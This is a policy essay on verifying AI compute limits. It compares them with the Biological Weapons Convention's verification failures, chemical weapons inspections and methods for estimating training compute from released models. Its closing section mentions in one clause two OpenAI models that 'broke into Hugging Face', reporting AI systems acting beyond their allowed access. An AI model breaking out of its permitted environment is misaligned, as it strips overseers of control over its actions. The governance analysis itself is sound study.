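A ban or a limit fails if a state can hide enough chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI, short of shutting off the chips, requires companies to report how they use their compute and auditors to verify the reports. Otherwise, a cheat could get around almost any restriction by using chips that nobody effectively monitors.

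Inspectors must be able to tell what the chips at known sites are doing. This is easier if the chips are only allowed to run inference, and almost unnecessary if they are switched off. But any rule that keeps data centers useful requires some version of the tools that Baker and colleagues consider easy to circumvent for now.

States also have to let the monitors in. Friedman reports that Plan A's individual writers give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and objects that they can't test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. Those odds are for the whole plan, which includes publishing research and placing data centers within a rival's reach. Governments might therefore be more willing to accept a narrower agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet.

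Lastly, compute has to keep limiting what AI can do. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time their treaty took effect, a model trained at its limit would be more capable, potentially much more, than one trained with the same compute today. Their research ban is meant to slow this progress, but counting chips helps verify the ban less than any other part of the treaty. If 16 H100s became enough to train a dangerous model in a few months, a verifier who had found and monitored every larger cluster could still miss the training.

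## How the Biological Weapons Convention banned development without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, banned the development of an entire class of weapons without any inspections to check compliance. It supplemented the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. Doctors can examine the victims of a germ attack, but the new ban applied to work inside laboratories and factories, where outsiders could see very little.

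### What Article I forbids

Under Article I, each party promises never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" weapons or equipment for delivering germs or toxins in war. The ban also covers the germs and toxins themselves, but only "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes.

The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't ban any germ outright. A vaccine maker may grow anthrax bacteria, but the same culture becomes illegal if its owner intends to put it in a bomb. The amount can be evidence of the purpose, since a company that needs a few liters for vaccine work would struggle to explain several thousand, but the convention sets no numerical limit.

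The Indian defense institute IDSA (2023) calls this an intent-based definition and credits it with keeping the ban current as biology advanced. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar definition but adds lists of chemicals and threshold quantities for verification. A threshold gives inspectors a quantity to measure, as a compute cap would for AI. Without one, they have to judge how the owner intends to use the material.

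Article I also doesn't mention research. A state may study a dangerous germ, and the convention doesn't specify where research ends and development begins. This matters most in biodefense, where scientists may want to make a weapon to learn how to protect people from it. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American research of this kind was pushing the treaty's limits. Rissanen (2002), who covered the convention's meetings in Geneva, heard from diplomats that the United States had left the work out of the annual declarations that parties are supposed to make.

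### What a suspicious state could do

Article V commits the parties to consult and cooperate when a problem arises. If that fails, Article VI lets a state take its evidence to the UN Security Council, and the parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. They include the convention's three official custodians, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United States and Britain, so each of these three could in practice block an investigation of itself.

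Russia is the only state that has ever filed an Article VI complaint, which it did in 2022, according to doc.surf's *Biological Weapons Convention*. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, sorts the ways of checking compliance into legally binding, politically binding and voluntary layers, and describes verification as an "elusive" fourth layer. Governments spent much of the 1990s trying to add verification.

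### Why the negotiators did without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before there was a treaty, and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His advisers saw little military value in weapons that act slowly and can drift back toward the attacker, especially for a country with nuclear weapons. Since the United States was giving them up whatever other countries did, it seemed that a Soviet violation would do the country little harm.

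American officials also doubted that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspections for chemical or biological weapons (Cross 2021). The Soviet government had demanded a joint ban on both until March 1971, when it agreed to a separate biological treaty. If the Americans had insisted on inspections, there would probably have been no convention. James Leonard, who negotiated it for the United States, called it a "gentleman's agreement".

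Cheating was unlikely to be detected because nobody would inspect, and the penalty was small because a veto could block the response. Deterrence requires the chance of detection times the penalty to exceed the gain from cheating (p × L > G), so the convention could deter only governments that saw almost nothing to gain from biological weapons. American officials had come to that view, but the Soviet leadership had not.

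### Biopreparat and the outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organization that officially did civilian work. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later inspected its institutes, describes it as a cover for the research, development and production of offensive biological weapons. Biopreparat ran alongside a military program that outsiders have never been able to examine.

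The first public sign of trouble was an accident in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow, where dozens of people died of anthrax in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, and the two governments argued about it for over a decade.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first doubted the American explanation, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and described 96 cases, 64 of them fatal, which they attributed to infected animals or meat. Meselson and several of his later co-authors thought their account plausible but wanted more evidence.

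*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports findings from visits to the city in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, notes from 42 autopsies, the names and dates on gravestones, and interviews with survivors and with the families and friends of 43 of the dead. They tabulated 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

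The team then worked out where patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 they could locate, 60 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther along the same line, sheep and cows had died in six villages, the most distant 50 kilometers away.

Five of the victims neither lived nor worked in the area, but had attended army reserve classes that began next to the laboratory on Monday, April 2. The first patients fell ill on April 4. Airport weather records showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday. Meselson and colleagues concluded that an aerosol of anthrax had escaped from the laboratory that day. The official explanation was false, although the official death count had been nearly right.

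The map of the victims is very strong evidence of a leak, but weaker evidence of a treaty violation, because it can't show what the spores were for. Officials at the laboratory said they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine, which Article I allows. To prove a violation, other governments needed someone who knew the purpose of the work.

### The defectors and the visits

By the mid-1980s the United States and Britain had collected much intelligence on a Soviet biological weapons program. Kelly writes that the evidence became credible enough to get their leaders' attention only when a defector came forward. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. George Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's account, and in 1990 Gorbachev invited American and British experts to see for themselves.

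The two sides then negotiated at length over which sites the visitors would see and for how long, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. When the team toured four of them in January 1991, the hosts kept it out of some laboratories at Obolensk by claiming quarantine rules. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said the milling machines were for grinding salt.

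A second defector, Biopreparat's former deputy director Kanatjan Alibekov (now Ken Alibek), had been on the Soviet side during these visits and confirmed the deception. He also told PBS Frontline that the Sverdlovsk leak happened because workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, admitted as Russia's president in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. In a joint statement that September, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Visits to military sites had to wait until the three governments agreed on procedures, which they never did.

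American and British teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, including Obolensk for a second time. At the other three, they saw signs of large-scale production since 1975, in hardened buildings with chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapon-filling lines. But the teams found no conclusive proof of weapons work, because every site could also have served peaceful purposes. Russia also counted neighboring facilities as separate sites, so a team that wanted to visit one had to give up a visit elsewhere.

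Russia demanded visits in return, including to two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits probably hadn't compromised any secrets, but the visits turned much of the American drug industry against inspections.

In October 1994 Russia finally presented its past weapons work, but the presentation fell far short of what the other two governments expected. The process ended in April 1996, when the American secretary of state did not answer a letter from the Russian foreign minister. Western experts who had seen the same evidence still disagreed about whether the Russian program was running, dormant or finished.

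### Iraq's missing growth medium

Iraq is a useful comparison because inspectors there had far greater powers. Iraq made its weapons before the convention bound it. A statement by the Republic of Iraq confirms that it ratified the treaty only in June 1991. Its obligation to disarm came from Security Council Resolution 687, adopted that spring after its defeat in the Gulf War. The resolution explicitly covered research facilities.

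The new UN Special Commission could inspect any site without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared it. Inspectors could also interview staff, copy records, take aerial photographs and remove samples from the country, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the commission's successor. They still missed a great deal at first. Iraq said it had done only military research, with ten people at a single site. It had cleaned its other sites before the first biological inspectors arrived in August 1991.

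Iraq's main biological weapons factory was Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad. Iraq claimed the plant would make animal feed. When inspectors first went there in September 1991, they noticed its isolation, bunkers and air defenses. But their samples tested negative, and they assumed that nobody would grow dangerous germs in a plant with such poor safety equipment. The Iraqi staff had accepted that risk. Inspectors also visited a vaccine plant that had made botulinum toxin and judged it legitimate. None of the intelligence tips they received mentioned Al Hakam, and none of the sites they checked because of those tips had been part of the program.

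What gave the program away was growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply. Foreign companies had sold it to Iraq, and the inspectors could ask them how much. The commission's findings appear in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), issued that April. Iraq had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. By its own account, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year:

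39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg per year = 195 years

The manufacturers guaranteed the medium for only four or five years, and the hospitals could have used about one tonne in that time. Hospitals normally buy it in packages of a kilogram or less, because it spoils soon after opening, but this shipment had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the rest to hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it along with the paperwork. It had earlier produced supporting documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

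The commission concluded there was a "high risk" that Iraq had made biological weapons, but the missing medium was not proof. Iraq refused to discuss the matter for weeks, then admitted on July 1, 1995, that it had run an offensive program and produced large amounts of two agents. It still denied putting them into weapons.

On August 7 General Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with germs or toxins, according to the United Nations' next report, issued in October. (UNMOVIC later put the number of bombs at 157.) Five weeks before Kamel left, pressure over the growth medium had led Iraq to admit producing the agents, but it admitted to the weapons only after he had gone.

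Sanctions also helped, because Iraq wanted to sell its oil again. Its deputy prime minister had told the commission in May that Iraq would resolve the biological question once the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. The missing medium gave the inspectors a reason to keep that question open. The method also depended on foreign sellers, since a country that made its own growth medium would have left no foreign invoices for inspectors to check.

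Some of Iraq's material remained unaccounted for even after Iraq admitted to its weapons program. Iraq had destroyed its weapons and many of its records in 1991 without witnesses. A former worker told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that about 550 kilograms of the "lost" growth medium had been used to make anthrax that Iraq never declared. Yet neither that team nor the UN found evidence that any bulk stocks had survived 1991. Missing material can be a sign of a secret program, but it can also keep people suspicious for years after the program has ended.

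### How long it took to find out

| How the program came to light | What the evidence established | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Accident at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Anthrax had escaped from a Soviet military laboratory | 4 years from the convention's entry into force to the leak, and 15 more to the published proof |
| Pasechnik's defection, 1989 | Biopreparat was developing weapons | 14 years from entry into force |
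| Growth-medium accounts, 1995 | Iraq had probably produced agents in bulk, which it then admitted | 10 years from the program's start in 1985, including almost 4 of inspections |

Each of these discoveries came too late to stop the weapons from being made. Iraq had filled and deployed its bombs and warheads by January 1991, before any inspector arrived, and the Soviet program had been running for more than a decade when Pasechnik defected. The four years it took to uncover Iraq's program was also fast by the standards of the convention, which gives nobody the right to enter a building or demand an invoice.

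Inspections did better at keeping Iraq from starting again. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq resumed biological weapons work after 1991, and its *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that Kamel and other senior Iraqis described the inspections as a deterrent. Sanctions were also in force, so the result can't be attributed to inspections alone. UNMOVIC also thought future inspectors were unlikely to get the same power to go anywhere and look at anything, which Iraq had accepted only after losing a war.

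## Why the convention's verification protocol failed, and what that shows about AI

Governments spent ten years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the attempt collapsed in 2001 and nobody has replaced it. It is probably the closest precedent for verifying limits on AI training, because in both cases inspectors would look for forbidden development in buildings full of equipment that also has peaceful uses. Only some of the reasons it failed apply to computer chips.

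### Twenty-one measures

In September 1991, while inspectors were already searching Iraq, the convention's parties asked a group of government experts whether verification was technically possible. The Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth chaired the group, which became known as VEREX. After four sessions in Geneva, VEREX (1993) reported on 21 verification measures.

Inspectors could carry out some measures from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, collecting declarations, comparing trade records and studying satellite pictures. Other measures required them to enter a site to interview staff, identify key equipment, audit records, take samples or examine workers medically. Inspectors could also leave people or instruments at a site to watch it continuously. The experts assessed how much each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, what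 it would cost, and how it would affect research and trade secrets.

The experts agreed that a verifier could not rely on any single measure. They tried five combinations, one of which joined declarations, shared information, satellite pictures and visual inspection. Some combinations revealed more than their measures would have separately. But certain weaknesses remained in every combination, and a few combinations made them worse.

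The same problem could affect the six layers of evidence that Baker and colleagues propose for AI. The earlier figure of 88% for all six together assumed that their failures were unrelated. Suppose instead that half of all secret runs have a cover story so good that no layer can break it, and that each layer has a 60% chance against the other half. Each layer still exposes 30% of runs, but together they expose only

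0.5 × (1 − 0.4^6) ≈ 50%

A vaccine plant provides this kind of cover because its tanks, staff and purchase records can all look as they would if the owner were honest.

VEREX expected trade data to serve as background for inspections. Less than two years later, sales records for growth medium did more to expose Iraq's program than any site visit. The closest equivalent for AI would be a record of who bought which chips.

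The experts also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine facility and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The governments reported that the access had not compromised commercial secrets. That was encouraging, but these were friendly exercises, so they don't show what a rival's inspectors might have learned or whether any inspector would have found a hidden weapons program.

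The report concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the convention. It assessed them only "from a scientific and technical standpoint", as its mandate required, and left governments to decide which ones they could accept.

### The draft protocol

A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding addition to the convention. The measures it negotiated were meant to cover all relevant facilities and be reliable, cheap and as unintrusive as possible, according to the mandate reproduced in Dando and Whitby (2025). Reliability and unintrusiveness were bound to conflict, because inspectors have to look closely to be reliable.

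Talks began in 1995. By 2001 the negotiators had a 343-page text full of square brackets, which marked the passages they disagreed about. Tóth, who chaired this group too, replaced it that spring with a 218-page "composite text" containing his own compromises. It had three main parts:

- **Declarations.** Governments would report their biodefense programs and certain other facilities, such as those working with listed germs.
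- **Visits.** A new international organization would regularly send staff to a random selection of the declared sites.
- **Investigations.** A government that suspected a violation could ask the organization to investigate a particular facility or activity.

Negotiators also wanted the organization to be able to investigate suspicious disease outbreaks. If that power had existed in 1979, outsiders might have reached Sverdlovsk while patients were still in the hospital, instead of 13 years later.

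### Why the United States rejected it

On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government would not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He said it would "do little to deter those countries seeking to develop biological weapons" and would put national security and business secrets at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

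His main argument was that there were too many facilities to track. Almost any sizable biological facility could be used for weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands. They opened, closed and moved too often for anyone to keep a complete list. Governments would therefore declare a nearly random set of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that set. Most of the visits would be in countries unlikely to be cheating.

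Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 and receives 50 visits a year. The chance that inspectors visit any particular site in a given year is

50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5%

Deterrence in the earlier example required a detection rate above 25%. A cheat would choose a site where detection is unlikely, and undeclared sites get no routine visits.

Mahley added that inspectors would learn little even at the right site. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. Two weeks earlier, his State Department colleague Lacey (2001) had told a House subcommittee that the convention was "inherently difficult to verify" and that only national intelligence could be relied on to detect cheating.

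Visits could reveal nothing about weapons and still reveal too much about everything else. A visitor who sees the size of a company's tanks can estimate its sales without learning whether the company's owner intends to make a weapon. Mahley pointed out that a company could protect its secrets by restricting what visitors saw, but that doing so might look suspicious and invite false accusations.

Biodefense posed a similar problem. Requiring governments to declare all of their biodefense work would expose that work's weak points, but allowing exceptions would let a cheat hide a weapons program among them. The United States had the most to lose because it had the largest declared program of any country in the talks. It also had borderline biodefense research to worry about.

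### The case for the protocol

Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, count more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states as having backed the chairman's text in the days before the American speech. The same three scholars had already called the US decision to reject the protocol a "huge mistake based on illogical assessments" in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001). James Leonard, who had negotiated the original convention for the United States, testified alongside Mahley in Congress that July. According to the State Department's introduction to Mahley (2001), *The Biological Weapons Convention*, Leonard admitted that the protocol had flaws but thought it would leave the country safer.

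The numerical argument is strong against routine visits but weaker against the protocol as a whole. If visits kept a cheating state from using its declared plants, which tend to be the best equipped, it would have to convert or build another site. Foreign intelligence might notice that, and an investigation under the protocol could follow. Without the protocol, the convention allowed only a complaint to the Security Council, which a veto could block.

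Iraq is also evidence that the most intrusive inspections can be useful, although few countries would grant inspectors the powers they had there.

There is little evidence either way on whether inspections expose commercial secrets. Neither the trial inspections nor the Russian visits to Pfizer are known to have exposed any. But much of the American drug industry opposed inspections, and a company that owns a valuable process has little reason to accept even a small risk for a treaty that doesn't help its business.

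The United States wasn't the only obstacle. Some governments wanted the protocol to abolish export controls on biological equipment, and one delegation wanted all references to protecting commercial secrets removed. Mahley also accused some participants of trying to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks. The talks might well have stalled over these demands later. The 50 states had endorsed the text only as a basis for a final decision and had not ratified it.

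Whitehair and Brugger (2001) reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the negotiations collapsed that summer. At the convention's review conference in December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group and its mandate. Almost all the other parties still supported the mandate, and the conference adjourned until November 2002 without agreeing on what to do next.

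### Twenty-five years later

Formal talks about verification resumed only after the parties set up a new working group in 2022. UNIDIR (2023) describes these talks as the first in 20 years. The group has seven topics on its agenda, including verification, and can decide only by consensus. Its terms, set out in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), leave the Ad Hoc Group's mandate unchanged, so that mandate still formally exists, although the United States tried to end it.

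The working group hoped to finish in December 2025 but closed that session without a final report, according to Guthrie (2025), who attends the meetings and publishes a daily account. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. But no government has to stand by any paragraph until all of them accept the whole text, Guthrie (2026) writes in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned whether verification measures could be "legally-binding". The right to restrict exports, one of the disputes of 2001, was still deeply contested, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

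Even if adopted in full, the draft would create another group to discuss verification rather than introduce inspections. One proposal, recorded in a United Nations transcript, is for the group to discuss prohibited activities, germs and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment for delivering them. VEREX started from much the same list in 1992.

The working group had five days to finish when its last scheduled session opened on December 7, 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement the whole process could implode.

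President Trump had appeared to offer a way forward in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, treated it as a useful political signal but noted that no expert expected AI alone to close the gap in the convention.

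Very little followed the promise. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a veteran observer of the talks, found no plan, fact sheet or working paper behind it. The American government held one lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill out their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his closing paragraph but did not connect it to AI.

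### What chemical weapons inspectors check

Chemical weapons pose many of the same problems, yet governments agreed to inspect for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans development as well as production and use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

Mahley explained why the United States could accept this treaty and not the biological protocol. The main ingredients of chemical weapons have legitimate uses, but it makes economic sense to produce them at only a limited number of plants. Because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive, those plants need recognizable equipment. Governments could therefore declare them all, and inspectors could visit them regularly. The discovery of an undeclared plant would itself raise questions.

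OPCW inspectors compare what a plant makes and consumes with what its government declared, and look for signs that the plant has made forbidden chemicals or diverted ingredients. They also watch governments destroy old weapons. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes, the world's entire declared stockpile.

Inspectors are much less able to check development. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research or medicine without declaring anything. A new poison may not be on the lists. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of its declared weapons. Six months later, a former Russian spy and his daughter nearly died in the English city of Salisbury from a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the lists did not yet include. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.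 Syria had given up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining the convention in 2013, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

If a party to the convention suspects undeclared work, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. Yet no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a search in return. Scher and colleagues count on challenge inspections to find hidden AI chips, so they would need states to be more willing to request them than they have been for chemical weapons.

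Chemical inspections work best on bulk production and worst on research, because a chemist can develop a poison in a small laboratory and needs a factory only to make a lot of it. This weakness matters less for AI. Inspectors would be looking for forbidden training, which is the expensive, conspicuous step for a frontier model, while making even a million copies afterward costs almost nothing.

Inspectors can count the shells in a depot and watch workers destroy them, but if they discover a forbidden model after training, they cannot similarly confirm that its owner has deleted every copy.

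### A germ laboratory and a training cluster

| | Laboratory making a biological weapon | Cluster of 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | A vial of germs, growth medium and ordinary tanks | Chips costing about $300 million, and roughly 14 megawatts of power |
| **Suppliers** | Many companies in many countries | A few chip designers, with one manufacturer, TSMC, making most of the chips |
| **Visible traces** | Often none | A large building with heavy power and cooling equipment |
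| **Destroying evidence** | Staff must clean rooms and equipment, and may miss something | Staff can delete the model and its records in minutes, but the chips remain |
| **Peaceful uses** | Vaccines, drugs, brewing | Serving customers, scientific computing, permitted training |
| **Secrets at risk** | Production methods, capacity, biodefense | Model weights, code, customers' data, possibly military work |
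| **Military exemption** | The convention permits protective research | Governments would have to negotiate one |

The most important difference between germs and AI chips may be that germs multiply. A state can grow a large stock from one hidden vial, so an inspector gains little by counting vials. Every chip in a secret cluster had to be made in a factory, and inspectors could in principle trace it from there.

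But counting chips would require much better bookkeeping than counting growth medium did. In Iraq, 44% of the medium imported in 1988 was missing, whereas a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would be only 1% of the total in a country that owned a million. A government with its own chip factories could also leave some of their output unrecorded.

Satellites can find data centers more easily than laboratories, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing. Governments have also misread remote evidence before. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998 after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to forbidden weapons.

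Evidence inside a data center is probably easier to destroy than evidence inside a bioweapons plant. The Sverdlovsk leak left bodies, gravestones and autopsy samples that scientists could study years later. A training run that goes as planned harms no one nearby, and once its owner has wiped the logs, only outside records such as electricity bills may show that the chips were busy. Those records can't show whether the chips were training a forbidden model or running a popular chatbot. Several of the AI proposals would therefore have devices record the work as it happens.

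### Which parts of the failure carry over

Routine visits failed over the objection that there were too many sites. For AI, the number of sites depends on the smallest cluster an agreement covers. A million H100s in clusters of 10,000 would fill 100 data centers, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. In clusters of 100, the same chips would be spread over 10,000 sites, about the number Mahley thought nobody could list. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s could therefore recreate the problem with biological sites, whereas a limit that affected only the largest clusters would be more like the chemical case. A census of existing clusters by size would show how low the limit could be before inspectors no longer had time to visit every site.

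Intent matters less for AI than it did for biology, because inspectors can check whether a training run exceeds a compute threshold without judging its purpose. VEREX warned in its report that many of its measures depended on agreed lists of germs, which were difficult to draw up. AI negotiators, by contrast, can already choose among several proposed thresholds.

American negotiators resisted defining the convention's terms more precisely because they feared that a fixed definition would narrow the ban as biology advanced. A FLOP threshold for AI training also becomes less effective when developers learn to do more with less compute.

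The problem of secrecy applies to AI almost unchanged, and may be worse. Someone who learned the layout of a Pfizer plant would still have had to build one, while someone who copies a model's weights has the product. AI companies and security agencies therefore have at least as much reason to refuse inspectors as drug companies did. A possible solution is equipment that checks one fact and reveals nothing else, like the sensor that made the 1987 missile treaty possible. Biologists never found a device that could distinguish a vaccine program from a weapons program. Engineers have a better chance with chips, because they can measure chip activity, but they have not yet shown that such a device would withstand a determined attempt to fool it.

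An AI agreement would also face the biodefense dilemma. Armed forces will want large models for cyberdefense and intelligence. If the agreement exempts their data centers, a government can move its forbidden training there. If it includes them, inspectors will ask to enter some of the most sensitive buildings in the country. The negotiators of 2001 tried to balance partial declarations against secrecy, and the United States concluded that their compromise provided too little disclosure and too little secrecy.

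Trade could also hinder negotiations again. Developing countries treated the biological protocol as a chance to loosen export controls, and China could reasonably ask why it should accept inspections while the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. Lewis adds that in conventional arms talks, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Negotiators could do the same with a compute threshold, especially if one side had better algorithms and needed less compute.

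The verification protocol needed agreement among dozens of states, some of which seemed to have little interest in a strong inspectorate. A first AI agreement could start with the two countries that have most of the leading developers. Lewis doubts that any formal agreement is likely soon and thinks more participants would make a meaningful one harder to reach.

But a country would probably gain more by cheating on an AI agreement than on the biological weapons convention. Lewis describes biological weapons as easy to make and hard to use, since they can infect the attacker. That helps explain why Washington could do without verification in 1972 and again in 2001. It would be much less comfortable with a rival secretly building superintelligence. Governments may therefore be willing to give up more for AI inspections than they were for biological ones, and they would also need those inspections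 to work better.

### If the compute needed keeps falling

Most of AI's advantages over biology come from the size of a frontier training run, and that size is not fixed. Suppose a dangerous model requires 10^25 FLOP to train today, or 29 days on 10,000 H100s. Suppose also that better methods cut the required compute by two-thirds each year, and that the developer still wants to finish in 29 days.

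| Years from now | Compute needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | about 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | about 120 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP | about 14 |

After four years, the developer would need only a few racks in an ordinary server room. After six, the cluster would fall below even Scher and colleagues' limit. Power lines and cooling towers would no longer reveal it, and it could be at any of tens of thousands of sites. Inspectors counting a country's million chips would have to notice that about 14 were missing, a discrepancy of 0.0014%.

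By then Mahley's argument about random visits would apply almost fully to AI. Verifiers would still benefit from chips being made in only a few factories, but they would depend mainly on informants and intelligence, as Western governments did with Biopreparat. Pasechnik defected 14 years after the convention entered into force. At the assumed rate of progress, a verification system built around large clusters would have about four years before verifiers had to depend mainly on such sources.

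## Can undeclared training be detected from outside?

A frontier training run still takes thousands of chips, and it usually ends in a product the developer wants people to use. Outsiders can examine the finished model or look for the chips.

### What a released model reveals

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models and estimates how much compute each one took to train. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the methods. If a developer has published the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D), analysts can apply the 6 × N × D rule. If it has published details of its hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak that large runs typically reach (30% to 50%).

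Analysts can do both for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. At 30% to 50% of the 16-bit peak, that comes to between 3 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the two methods agree well. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. An outsider who used the 8-bit peak would have got 6 to 10 × 10^24 FLOP, up to three times too much.

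These calculations depend on numbers that DeepSeek chose to publish. The policy analyst Gregory Allen testified to Congress that the chip hours cover only the final, successful pretraining run and leave out hundreds of earlier experiments. DeepSeek's V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026, was harder to assess. Reuters reported that Huawei's Ascend chips had done some of the training, but as Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out, Huawei did not specify which stage. Pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning, so the type of chip revealed little about the size of the run.

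When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This works only while higher scores go with more training compute. Each of OpenAI's new GPT models had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend. OpenAI did not continue it, so an estimate that assumed a better model needed a bigger pretraining run would have been far too high.

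A company's spending and power use give only a loose upper limit on its training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The gap is more than 900,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do 10^27 FLOP in about a month at 40% of peak. Even a correct total wouldn't show how much compute went into one model. Epoch AI thinks most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

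Epoch AI is 90% confident that its best estimates of training compute are within a factor of 3 of the truth, weaker ones within a factor of 10, and the most speculative within a factor of 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is in the last group because it relies on secondhand reports. For a model estimated at 10^25 FLOP with that much uncertainty, the 90% range runs from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. A training run at the low end would be legal under all four proposals that set a threshold, but one at the high end would violate two of them.

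### When there is no model to examine

None of this helps with an unreleased model, such as one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders have no benchmark scores for it, and its developer has no reason to publish its dimensions. Even a released model may have finished training months before it came out.

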